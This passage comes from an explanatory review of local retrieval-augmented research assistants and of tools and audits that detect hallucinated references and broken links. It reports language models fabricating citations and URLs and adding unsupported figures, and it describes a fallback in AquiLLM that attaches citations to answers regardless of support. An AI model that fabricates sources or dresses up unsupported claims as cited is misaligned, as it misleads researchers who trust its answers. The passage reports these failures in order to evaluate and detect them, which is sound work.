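AquiLLM runs two searches for each question. One compares embeddings, and the other matches *trigrams* (sequences of three characters), which helps with names such as "c_model_mag" that are not ordinary words. The software pools and reranks the results and passes the best to the language model. That model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B that an independent developer had trained further on examples derived from Anthropic's Claude. Boscoe and colleagues picked it because it seemed to reason better and use tools more consistently than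 the original, though they know of no published benchmark for it.

Like OpenScholar, AquiLLM accepts citations only to chunks that its search returned. Clicking a citation opens the document with the passage highlighted, so a reader can check a claim in seconds. If the model doesn't cite properly, a fallback produces a response with citations anyway, which could make an unsupported answer look supported.

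### Good at lookup, poor at comparison

The astronomers proposed questions from their own work, and the research team chose ten. The group agreed on a reference answer for each. Every astronomer then asked AquiLLM each question up to three times and rated the responses for faithfulness from 1 to 5, with a written comment. This produced 141 usable responses, of which 140 had ratings. The mean rating was 3.80; 68.6 per cent of ratings were 4 or 5, and 17.9 per cent were 1 or 2.

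| Type of question | Number of questions | Responses | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific interpretation | 1 | 15 | 4.73 |
| Factual retrieval | 4 | 60 | 4.17 |
| Metadata lookup | 1 | 14 | 3.64 |
| Explanation for newcomers | 1 | 13 | 3.62 |
| Comparison | 3 | 39 | 2.97 |

One of the factual questions was about the maximum redshift in a dataset. (Redshift is the stretching of a galaxy's light, which astronomers use to estimate the galaxy's distance.) A comparison question was about what had changed in a sky survey between its second and third data releases. To answer that, the system has to find the right passage about each release and compare them. One astronomer wrote that "when asked to reason across papers it fell apart".

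The gap may be slightly wider than the table shows. Ten questions, five people and three attempts should have given 150 responses, and six of the nine missing ones were answers to comparison questions. The team removed them as incomplete. If they were incomplete because the system had failed, removing them made its results look better than they were.

Boscoe and colleagues conclude that the system struggles to combine several sources. This is plausible, but they labeled two of the three highest-scoring questions as requiring synthesis. One asked how well a model reconstructs the bright lines in a galaxy's spectrum, and the other asked how much of a dataset another model needs before its performance levels off. The weakness may therefore be narrower than synthesis in general, since the system seems to do worst when it has to compare two or more things.

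### Six ways the answers failed

Boscoe and colleagues sorted the raters' complaints into six groups. In the group they call *hallucinated scientific details*, the model added plausible but unsupported numbers or technical claims. For example, it reported a 2.4-fold difference in bias (systematic error) between two models that predict redshift, when the source supported a 1.2-fold difference.

*Unsupported synthesis* occurred when the evidence was scattered. When asked how a survey calculates the brightness measure c_model_mag, AquiLLM first wrote that it could not find the method, then gave an explanation that the retrieved passages didn't support.

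*Retrieval mismatch* covers searches that went wrong. Some responses referred to tables or documents without identifying them, and others reported that information was missing when it was in the collection. *Subtle factual drift* covers answers that were nearly right. One described a trend correctly but gave the wrong value for the scatter and left out important conditions. Such errors are probably the most dangerous for a newcomer to the group, who has no reason to doubt the number.

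*Overconfident interpretation* appeared when the model explained why astronomers use the letter z both for redshift and for one of the colour bands in their images. It asserted explanations that the documents supported only weakly. Finally, in *failure under ambiguity*, the model answered a vague question without asking what the user meant. For example, one question was about the channels of the galaxy data "in this survey", although the collection covered several surveys. In some responses, the model picked one.

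None of these is a fabricated reference. They are mostly unsupported claims and wrong facts.

When someone repeated a question that AquiLLM had already searched for successfully, it sometimes answered without any visible search. It may have reused passages from earlier in the conversation or answered from the model's memory, and the user could not tell which. This can happen because AquiLLM leaves the model some choice over its tools. OpenScholar avoids the problem by requiring a search before each answer.

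### What the ratings can and cannot show

The study's largest gap is the lack of a comparison with the same model answering the same questions without retrieval, so the mean of 3.80 does not show how many errors retrieval prevented. Boscoe and colleagues ruled out testing a commercial RAG service because they would have had to send it the unpublished documents. That is a fair reason, but they could still have switched off AquiLLM's own search. They plan to vary the reranking and other components and to test another local system.

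The ratings are also hard to interpret. Each astronomer generated and rated their own responses, so no two people scored the same text. When scores for a question differed, one answer may have been better or one rater more generous. For two of the comparison questions, fewer than half the ratings fell within one point of the question's average, while for the three best-scoring questions all of them did. The form did not define what a 3 or a 4 meant. Because raters compared responses with the agreed reference answers, the scores measure correctness as well as faithfulness. If the search missed a passage and the model truthfully reported finding nothing, the response could still get a 1.

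Three of the five categories, including interpretation, had only one question each, so the interpretation score of 4.73 is the average of fifteen responses to the same question. The contrast between retrieval and comparison is better supported, but it still depends on seven questions from one group that had used AquiLLM for about a year. The test also left out emails, meeting notes and other informal material, which the system was originally built to handle. Stark and colleagues say that nobody has yet measured how well it does this.

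### Local models with and without tools

MuninAI, a self-hosted system from Leipzig University, has had the kind of comparison that AquiLLM lacks. Fischer and colleagues gave three open-weight models 199 multiple-choice biology questions, each with its source paper in the local collection. They tested each model alone, with the five best-matching documents added to the prompt, and with tools that let it search repeatedly and read full papers. They ran the version with tools with and without internet access.

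| Correct answers | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3.8-27B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 33.7% | 38.7% | 40.7% |
| Five documents in the prompt | 12.6% | 21.1% | 10.1% |
| Tools, no internet | 70.4% | 66.3% | 48.2% |
| Tools and internet | 86.9% | 87.4% | 56.3% |

Without the internet, the tools still helped both Qwen models a great deal, but the gain for gpt-oss-20b was too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen3.8 scored about 21 percentage points lower offline than online, mainly because it declined more questions. When it answered, it was right 91.7 per cent of the time offline and 94.6 per cent online. A group that keeps everything local may therefore get fewer answers, but not many more wrong ones.

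Simple retrieval did worse than no retrieval. The five retrieved documents were only abstracts, which often lacked the detail in question, and the Qwen models then declined to answer instead of guessing. The third model usually stopped without giving any answer. These results can't be used to judge AquiLLM, because it searches chunks of full text. They are also little help in judging how well retrieval works for comparing papers, because each question had only one source paper.

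MuninAI's best scores came with some loss of privacy. With full internet access, its web search sends queries to a commercial service. In the Leipzig installation, users' messages also pass through a rented web server.

### Knowing when to refuse

AquiLLM's answer about c_model_mag shows why refusing to answer matters. In MuninAI, the tool that reads papers must return the exact sentence supporting its answer or report that it found none. Fischer and colleagues tested the effect of this rule by removing the source papers for 50 questions and turning off the internet. Of the questions that each model had answered correctly with the paper present, the Qwen models declined to answer 88 and 89 per cent, and gpt-oss-20b declined 80 per cent. Qwen3.6 gave only three wrong answers, Qwen3.8 gave one and gpt-oss-20b gave none. These percentages come from only 20 to 32 questions per model.

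The team also asked each model about 100 papers that do not exist, and counted no invented citations to the local collection in 300 trials. But 13 of Qwen3.8's 100 refusals also cited a real paper from the collection. The researchers read only four of these to see whether the model offered the paper as related work or as the one requested, which makes the count of zero less certain.

Another way to decide when to refuse is to ask the model how confident it is. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami, 2025) describes RA-FSM, which does this for questions about photonics, the engineering of light. When confidence is low, RA-FSM splits the question into parts and searches again, up to five times. With the confidence threshold at 0.5, it declined 28.3 per cent of 60 questions. Its answers matched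 the reference 85 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a plain GPT model, and contradicted it 3 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent. RA-FSM runs on OpenAI's hosted models, so these results are evidence about refusal but not about local deployment.

Some of this gain may come from leaving out hard questions rather than from better answers, but that doesn't seem to explain all of it, because RA-FSM still led by 88 per cent to 79 on the questions where it was confident. However, its confidence scores differed from actual accuracy by an average of 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because they were too high. Statistical correction halved the error. Requiring a supporting sentence, as MuninAI does, gives the software something more reliable to check than the model's confidence score, although Fischer and colleagues found that the model misread the sentence it quoted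 in about 9 per cent of answers.

### ACL-Verbatim: answers in the papers' own words

One way to keep a model from misstating a source is to quote the source instead of having the model write the answer. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers only with passages copied word for word from papers. The system covers about 114,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, a public library of research on language and computing.

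As in ordinary RAG, the software first retrieves chunks, here five per query. A small model with 150 million parameters then reads the query with each chunk and labels every token as evidence or not. The software copies the evidence into a template with citations. Because the model only labels tokens, it can't change a number or add a claim. A general language model can also extract the evidence, but it has to reproduce the passages itself, so the software must check its copy against the source.

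The team trained the small model on thousands of chunks in which Qwen3.6 35B had marked useful passages. They tested the small model on 20 machine-generated queries with five chunks each. Team members marked the relevant passages by hand and judged 53 of the 100 chunks irrelevant. Precision here is the share of extracted words that the annotators had marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the system extracted.

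| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL-Verbatim's small model | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, asked for whole passages | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 |
| Mistral Small, asked for whole passages | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |

The small model extracted nothing from 60 chunks, so it must have missed at least seven relevant ones. Mistral Small extracted nothing from only 35, so it must have quoted from at least 18 irrelevant ones. Extracting too little is probably better than extracting too much for a tool meant to avoid misleading its users, but the small model still missed more than half of the words the annotators considered useful.

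The small model's lead over GLM-5 is shaky. Its reported score uses the labelling threshold that worked best on these same 100 chunks. At a threshold of 0.5, its F1 was 49.3, almost the same as GLM-5's. The annotators also wrote the paper, and they could not properly measure how far they agreed. The small model's practical advantage is clearer. It took about half a second per chunk on an ordinary processor, and the whole pipeline can run without a graphics processor, according to KR Labs' *Verbatim RAG*, the documentation for the underlying software. A group with private papers could use it without renting an H100.

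### What copying rules out

The title of the ACL-Verbatim paper promises "hallucination-free question answering". This is true in the sense that every sentence comes from a real document. Copying the passage would have kept AquiLLM's 1.2 from becoming 2.4. But the test measured how well the system selects text, not whether people drew correct conclusions from it.

Copied text can mislead when it loses its context. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people check 1,600 news summaries that 16 older systems had assembled from extracts, and 30.3 per cent had at least one problem. One summary placed "More than 200 climbers have died" next to "to clean up the trash", falsely suggesting that the climbers died cleaning up trash rather than trying to reach the top of Everest. False connections like this were uncommon. More often, a summary left out what a word such as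 "he" or "that" referred to. ACL-Verbatim can also extract fragments shorter than a sentence, so it could quote a result without the conditions of the experiment. A reader would have to use the citation to look for the missing context.

The search can fail as well. The team generated one query from a 1991 paper about parsing, the analysis of sentence structure. The search returned five chunks, all from four other papers. The annotators found two of the chunks relevant, but a user looking for the 1991 paper's method would have received accurate quotations about something else.

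Extraction also cannot answer a question if nobody has written down the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), an early paper on RAG, gives this as a reason to let the model write its own answers. On one set of questions, its system was right 11.8 per cent of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer, while an extractive system would have scored zero. Some of those answers presumably came from clues in the documents and others from the model's memory.

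An extractive system could answer the astronomers' survey question directly only if one of the documents already listed the changes between data releases. Otherwise, it could return a passage about each release and leave the reader to find the differences. If a paper gave the bias of two models without their ratio, the system could quote both numbers, but the reader would still have to divide them.

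## Checking references against open bibliographic databases

OpenScholar and AquiLLM can cite only what their searches return, but a manuscript submitted to a journal may contain references from chatbots without this restriction. Each reference therefore has to be looked up, which a program can do in free bibliographic databases for a few cents per paper. A failed lookup is hard to interpret because lookups of real references can fail too, and real references outnumber invented ones by hundreds to one.

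### How a lookup works

A checker first has to find the references and split them into fields such as title, authors and year. For PDFs, many checkers use GROBID, an open-source program that turns papers into structured text. Others use a language model, such as the open-weight gpt-oss-20b in *Hallucination Detector* (2026).

The next step is to search for the title. Crossref holds records for more than 140 million works that publishers have registered with a DOI, a permanent identifier. Semantic Scholar, which OpenScholar also searches, indexes over 200 million papers. OpenAlex combines Crossref, PubMed and other sources and covers open-access and non-English work better, though the quality of its records varies. Because no database is complete, *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a checker that searches Crossref first and then the other two if the match is poor.

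Titles often differ from the database record by a hyphen or a typing error, so the program measures how close they are. A common measure uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into the other:

similarity(a, b) = 1 − lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built CiteVerifier, an open-source reference checker, for a large audit in *GhostCite*. It accepts a reference when the title similarity exceeds 0.9. An 80-character title with 4 wrong characters has a similarity of 1 − 4/80 = 0.95 and passes, while one with 12 wrong characters has a similarity of 0.85 and fails.

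A check of titles alone will pass a real title with invented authors. CheckIfExist therefore lowers its confidence when the title matches well but the authors do not:

confidence = title score − 0.5 × (100 − author score)

A reference with a perfect title match but half the authors wrong scores 100 − 25 = 75, and it loses more points if it lists names that appear in no database record.

If CiteVerifier doesn't find a reference in its first search, it tries a computer science index and Google Scholar, then the open web. If it still finds nothing, a language model reads the raw reference again, in case the first reading garbled the title, and CiteVerifier starts the search over.

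Xu and colleagues give examples of the references that remain after these checks. A NeurIPS 2025 paper cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, which does not seem to exist. An IJCAI 2021 paper cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", a real paper whose title the citing authors had shortened beyond recognition. A USENIX Security 2022 paper, published before the release of ChatGPT, cites a 2021 conference paper that is not in the conference's proceedings. Because some references were untraceable before chatbots existed, any count of those chatbots have added needs a baseline.

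### An audit of 111 million references

The largest use of the method so far is *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) hold preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. PubMed Central holds published biomedical articles.

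A search of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex matched 95.1 per cent of the references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33 per cent. It also corrected badly extracted titles, which cut the share to 1.54 per cent. The team looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

Some real references still went unmatched. The unmatched share was fairly stable before 2023, so Zhao and colleagues treated it as the method's normal error and counted only the later excess as hallucinated. This method can estimate the total for an archive but can't identify which references are hallucinated. Suppose that 5 references in 1,000 went unmatched in 2021 and 9 in 1,000 in 2025. The estimate is then 4 hallucinated references per 1,000. But the only information about each of the 9 is that the program found no match, so the most anyone can conclude about a particular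 one is that it has a 4 in 9 chance of being hallucinated.

| Archive | Estimated hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Projecting these trends to the end of the year gives 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025. Almost two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team checked a random tenth of the papers and evidently scaled up the result.

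The estimate depends on the baseline staying flat. If authors had started citing more material that the databases miss, the excess would have grown even without language models. That probably doesn't explain most of the excess, because it is larger in arXiv subfields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with such signs. Zhao and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound because they were lenient about spelling and checked only titles.

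The rise in unmatched references is spread across many authors rather than concentrated among a few careless ones. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1. The typical author seems to have accepted a handful of suggested references without looking them up.

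Existing safeguards caught few of these references. The team estimated from 30,981 manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators that 78.8 per cent of non-existent citations pass moderation, which is not designed to check references. The team also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into their published versions, which still contained 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated citations. This second figure may be a little high if some of those references were real works missing from the databases, because authors would have had no reason to remove them.

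The databases are also becoming less reliable as evidence that a work exists. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that entries with no real publication behind them have multiplied since 2024. Their method accepts a title if several papers cite it, so a fabricated reference will pass once enough authors copy it.

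### A second audit with a much lower count

In a letter published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University reported an audit of references in biomedical papers. The team checked only references with a PubMed identifier. If the identifier led to a record that didn't match the reference, their system searched for the cited title elsewhere, and a language model helped separate fabrications from harmless differences such as abbreviated titles. Of the 97.1 million references checked, 4,046 were fabricated, spread across 2,810 articles, according to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one co-author works. In one article, 18 of 30 references were fake.

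The share of PubMed-indexed papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. The rate was 57 per cent higher in review articles, which doctors often rely on, than in other papers. The article gives a total of 4,406 fabricated references, which appears to be a slip for 4,046.

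Both audits found the steepest rise from mid-2024 onwards, but Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is twice what Topaz's team found in just over three years. Much of the difference comes from which references each audit checked. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so Topaz's system could examine a fabricated reference only if it carried another paper's identifier. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the audit excluded the 23 per cent of references without an identifier. Most fabrications are probably among these. Practical Neurology adds that the validation estimated how many of the flagged references were truly fabricated, but not how many fabrications the system missed. Topaz's total of 4,046 is therefore best read as a minimum.

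### Why most flags can be wrong

Because fake references are rare, even an accurate checker can flag more real references than fake ones, which is a problem for an editor who must judge a particular reference. At arXiv's rate, 10,000 references contain about 39 fakes. A checker that catches 97 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags only 1.5 per cent of real references would flag 38 of the 39 fakes, but also 149 of the 9,961 real references. Only 38 of its 187 flags, about one in five, would be correct.

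In general, if b is the share of references that are fake, r the share of fakes that the checker catches and f the share of real references that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is small, f matters far more than r. In this example, raising r from 97 to 100 per cent would add one correct flag, while halving f would remove 75 false alarms.

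Xu and colleagues show the effect by running the same checker, CiteVerifier, on two very different sets of references. For the first set, they asked 13 language models for computer science references and extracted 331,809. CiteVerifier rejected half, with rates ranging from 14 to 95 per cent by model. The highest rates were close to those in the OpenScholar study. The team checked 400 of the rejected references by hand and confirmed that 392 (98 per cent) were fabricated.

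They then ran the checker on 2.2 million references in 56,381 published papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. After the team removed extraction errors, 2,530 flags remained, and sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them. Only 739, or 29 per cent, were invalid. Another 1,301 were real papers, and 490 were websites, code and other non-academic sources. The false alarms were less than 0.1 per cent of all the references but outnumbered the correct flags by more than two to one.

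The team also checked 400 references that the program had accepted and found none invalid. With so small a sample, the true rate of invalid references could still be as high as about 0.75 per cent. That would mean more than 16,000 missed references, so the figure of 739 is also a minimum.

Bad text extraction causes many false alarms. *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026), later retitled *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, sorted 939 references from AI survey papers after a checker had failed to find them. It judged 737 to be real references corrupted by PDF extraction, and only 48 had no recognisable match. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) also found that most suspicious references were ordinary errors or valid variants, although 30 were hallucinations.

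### How current checkers compare

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on artificial and naturally occurring errors. To make the artificial fakes, they altered real references, for example by swapping a keyword in the title, adding an author or changing the year, and had models invent titles. This set had 2,500 fakes and 3,586 real references. The natural set came from manuscripts and had 467 fakes and 2,889 real references. In the table, precision is the share of flags that were right, and each cell gives the result on artificial cases, then on natural ones.

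| Checker | Fakes caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97% / 95% | 4% / 5% | 95% / 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% / 75% | 14% / 14% | 79% / 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% / 78% | 0% / 48% | 100% / 21% |
| GPTZero | 72% / 72% | 17% / 47% | 74% / 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% / 75% | 94% / 26% | 42% / 32% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved almost identically on the two sets, but its precision fell from 79 to 46 per cent, entirely because fakes made up 14 per cent of the second set, compared with 41 per cent of the first. GPT-5.2 did get worse, wrongly flagging almost half of the real references in the second set after flagging none in the first. Newer models have replaced all three general models, so the older models' scores are mainly useful as a warning about testing on artificial cases. Shi and colleagues also found that the general models did not reliably run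 a search even when told to.

CiteAudit, the team's own system, performs the most steadily. It uses a language model to read each reference, then searches the web and, if necessary, Google Scholar and publishers' pages. It accepts the reference only if every field it checks is consistent with the evidence. But at its 5.2 per cent false alarm rate on natural cases, it would flag about 37 of the 10,000 arXiv references correctly and 514 wrongly. Its definition of a fake is also broad enough to include some references to real papers that give the wrong venue.

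Shi and colleagues argue that their artificial fakes are realistic because GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught the same share of them as of real-world fakes. But this comparison left out genuine references, of which GPTZero wrongly flagged 17 per cent in the artificial set and 47 per cent in the real-world set. The artificial set therefore seems to imitate fake references well but doesn't capture how messy genuine ones are.

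The open-source tools performed less well in an outside test. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) checked 104 references from three documents by hand, then ran five of the tools on them.

| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Real references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
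| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

If CheckIfExist performed this badly on the 10,000 arXiv references, fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be correct. Three documents are too few to establish a general rate, however, and badly extracted PDFs may have hurt some tools more than others. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the problems. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) designed it to run offline on an ordinary laptop, so a group can check an unpublished manuscript without sending it anywhere. Its local databases cover mainly computing and related fields.

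Definitions also affect the results. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, who built RefChecker, count a reference as hallucinated in *Phantom References* (2026) if the work doesn't exist or the author list is substantially wrong. By that standard, roughly one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 has at least two likely hallucinated references. Xu and colleagues, who flagged references by title and confirmed each case by hand, found at least one invalid reference in only 1.6 per cent of 2025 papers across eight conferences, including those two. The gap is probably due partly to the broader definition in *Phantom References* and partly to false alarms among the unconfirmed flags. RefChecker cost about four cents per paper in one large scan, so a conference could easily run it on every submission and concentrate on checking the references it flags.

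*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested only references that models had generated, 69,557 in total from ten models. A program scored each reference against Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, with title similarity worth 60 per cent of the score and authors and year 20 per cent each. The main results counted any reference scoring below 80 out of 100 as hallucinated, and rates ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are probably too high, although Naser calls them conservative. When another model searched the web for a sample of the references, it found that 71 of 75 with scores between 65 and 79 were real, as were 8 of the 75 that had scored lowest.

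Naser also looked for ways to spot fabricated references without a database. When at least three models suggested the same work, it was real 95.6 per cent of the time. A small classifier that saw only the text of a reference ranked a random fabricated reference as more suspicious than a random real one about 83 per cent of the time, even for a model absent from its training data. That is accurate enough to decide which references to check first. Asking a chatbot whether a reference is valid works much worse. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models with online search 50 valid and 50 invalid references from published papers. Their average accuracy was 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

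### Whether the source supports the claim

None of these tests catches unsupported claims, which are much more common than fabricated references. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) cites an analysis of leading science journals that found an average error rate of 25 per cent. Human authors presumably made most of those errors.

The open-source program SemanticCite checks for this error. It needs the full text of the source, which it cuts into chunks of 512 characters. A language model first reduces the citing sentence to its claim, for example by dropping the names from "Smith et al. found that exercise lowers cardiovascular risk by 30 per cent". The program then retrieves 15 chunks by meaning and 15 by keyword, and a reranker picks the best three. A language model labels the claim supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain, and gives its reasons with the relevant passages. The partial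 label covers claims that drop a qualification, such as a claim that exercise "guarantees" a benefit that the source found only in some studies.

Haan trained three small models for the final step and tested them on 112 examples. The two larger ones, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, chose the right label about 66 per cent of the time, and the smallest was right 50 per cent of the time. On weighted accuracy, which gives partial credit for near misses, the larger two scored 84 per cent. This measure is generous, because a program that answered "partially supported" every time would score at least 67 per cent on any test without uncertain cases.

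GPT-4.1 supplied the right answers, with no human labels, so 66 per cent is the rate of agreement with another language model. If GPT-4.1 misread a paper, a small model that read it correctly was marked wrong. Haan acknowledges this, and says missing full texts are the main obstacle to better accuracy. When a paper is behind a paywall, the program has only the abstract, which rarely includes the conditions of an experiment. The program also judges each source separately, so two papers that each support half of a sentence both get the partial label, whereas Liu and colleagues' scoring rule would credit them together.

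The base-rate problem is milder here because unsupported claims are common, but lower accuracy cancels much of the benefit. Suppose that 2,500 of 10,000 citations are unsupported, and a checker correctly classifies two-thirds of the supported citations and two-thirds of the unsupported ones. It flags 1,667 unsupported citations and misses 833, but also flags 2,500 supported ones, so 40 per cent of its flags are correct. That is twice the precision of the arXiv example, but each flag takes longer to resolve because someone has to read the paper.

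Given a passage from a paper, *CiteGuard* (2025) looks for the work the passage should cite, which could help an author replace a bad reference. It finds the correct citation nearly as well as people do, and people judged its alternative suggestions relevant. It depends on Semantic Scholar, so it can't suggest papers missing from that database.

### What publishers and conferences now do

Rules on hallucinated references are new and vary widely. Badalova and Mayr cite a *Nature* report that researchers who use hallucinated references face a ban from arXiv. They also note that ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology, found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers during its final checks. Its organisers issued a statement on desk rejection (rejection without review) for papers with hallucinated references. The chairs of ICLR 2026 warned authors about fabricated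 citations, according to Xu and colleagues, and publishers such as IEEE require authors to disclose their use of AI, although disclosure does not detect fake references.

The journal publisher Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts with suspect references back to the authors. It usually rejects a submission if such references make up more than a small proportion of the list or seriously affect the paper's integrity. Another publisher, PLOS, was still exploring systematic screening. It does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent.

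Reviewers are unlikely to catch faulty references. In Xu and colleagues' survey of 94 researchers, 76.7 per cent of reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly, and 41.5 per cent of authors admitted copying reference entries without checking them. Topaz's team wants publishers to run automated checks before peer review begins. Given the false alarm rates above, it would be sensible for a person to confirm each flag and let the author produce the cited paper, especially where the penalty is a ban.

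Editors also disagree about papers already in print. In a commentary published with the *Lancet* letter, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz would retract a paper only when the fake references are central to its conclusions, and correct the rest. He told Retraction Watch that 91 per cent of the affected papers had only one or two fake references, many of them probably honest mistakes. At the time of his audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected papers.

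## urlhealth: letting a model test its own links

Bibliographic databases cover papers and books, but a chatbot with web search also cites news stories, government guidance and company pages, which no catalogue lists. The simplest way to check such a citation is to request the page and see whether it loads. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used this check to measure how often commercial systems cite addresses that don't work. They then turned it into a small open-source program, urlhealth, and let three models call it while answering questions. The final answers contained very few links that urlhealth recognised as broken, but the program could not classify 10 to 20 per cent of the links the models proposed.

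### Invented and stale links

A link can fail because it is *stale*, meaning the page has moved or disappeared. This happens to careful human authors too. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of the web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. A link can also fail because the model *invented* the address of a page that never existed, which is a fabricated reference like a made-up paper.

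To tell the two apart, the team used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They labelled a failed link stale if the archive held a copy from any date, and hallucinated if it held none. They applied this test to answers that ten systems had given to 100 research questions in Chinese and English.

| System | Links tested | Failed | Labelled invented | Labelled stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
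| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini Search Preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
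| GPT-4o Search Preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

All ten systems could search the web, so search alone does not stop a model from writing a false address. It does seem to help a good deal. In an earlier medical study that Rao and colleagues cite, only 40 to 70 per cent of links from models without web access were valid.

The table leaves out three systems whose links were all labelled "hallucinated". Rao and colleagues took this as a sign that those systems had not really searched the web. If the systems did invent all their links, the true range is much wider than 3 to 13 per cent.

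Across all the links they cited, the two deep research agents, which search and read in many steps before writing a long report, invented 10.7 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent for the eight ordinary models with search. The agents' higher rate mostly reflects one Google product from 2025, Gemini's agent. It cited about 113 links per question, while OpenAI's cited about 41, so it supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5 per cent of its links, which is below the average for the ordinary models.

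Rao and colleagues suspect that an agent working in many steps may combine parts of the URLs it has read into plausible new ones. OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it has opened. The researchers could not inspect either product's inner workings to check.

A second, much larger dataset contains 168,021 links from GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they answered experts' questions in 32 fields. Of these links, 8.2 per cent failed, with rates from 5.4 per cent in business to 11.4 per cent in theology. The highest rate for a single model in a large field was 17.4 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on healthcare. The team took the links from the records of the models' search tools, not the text of the answers, so a failure usually means that the search engine supplied a bad address rather than that the model made one up. Even a system that cites only what its search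 returned, as OpenScholar does, would therefore need a link checker if it searched the open web.

### How the program decides

urlhealth is 83 lines of Python. Suppose an answer links to a university's page about caffeine and reaction time. According to the package's documentation, PyPI's *urlhealth*, the program first sends a request for the page's status without its content. Some servers refuse such requests, in which case it asks for the whole page. The server replies with a three-digit code.

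If the code is 200, the page loaded and the link gets the label LIVE. If the code is 404, the server has no such page, and the program checks the Wayback Machine for a copy. If the archive has one, perhaps of a page the university has since deleted, the link gets the label DEAD, and the program also returns the address of the copy, which the model could cite instead. If the archive has no copy, the label is LIKELY_HALLUCINATED.

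Anything else produces UNKNOWN. For example, the university's server might return a 403 code because it blocks automated visitors, or it might not respond within the default limit of ten seconds.

The survey of the ten systems used a harsher rule. It treated every error code except 403 as a failure, along with timeouts and lost connections, and checked for an archived copy after each failure. If the university's server was down for an hour and the archive had no copy of the page, the survey would label the link hallucinated, while urlhealth would label it UNKNOWN.

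### When the archive has no copy

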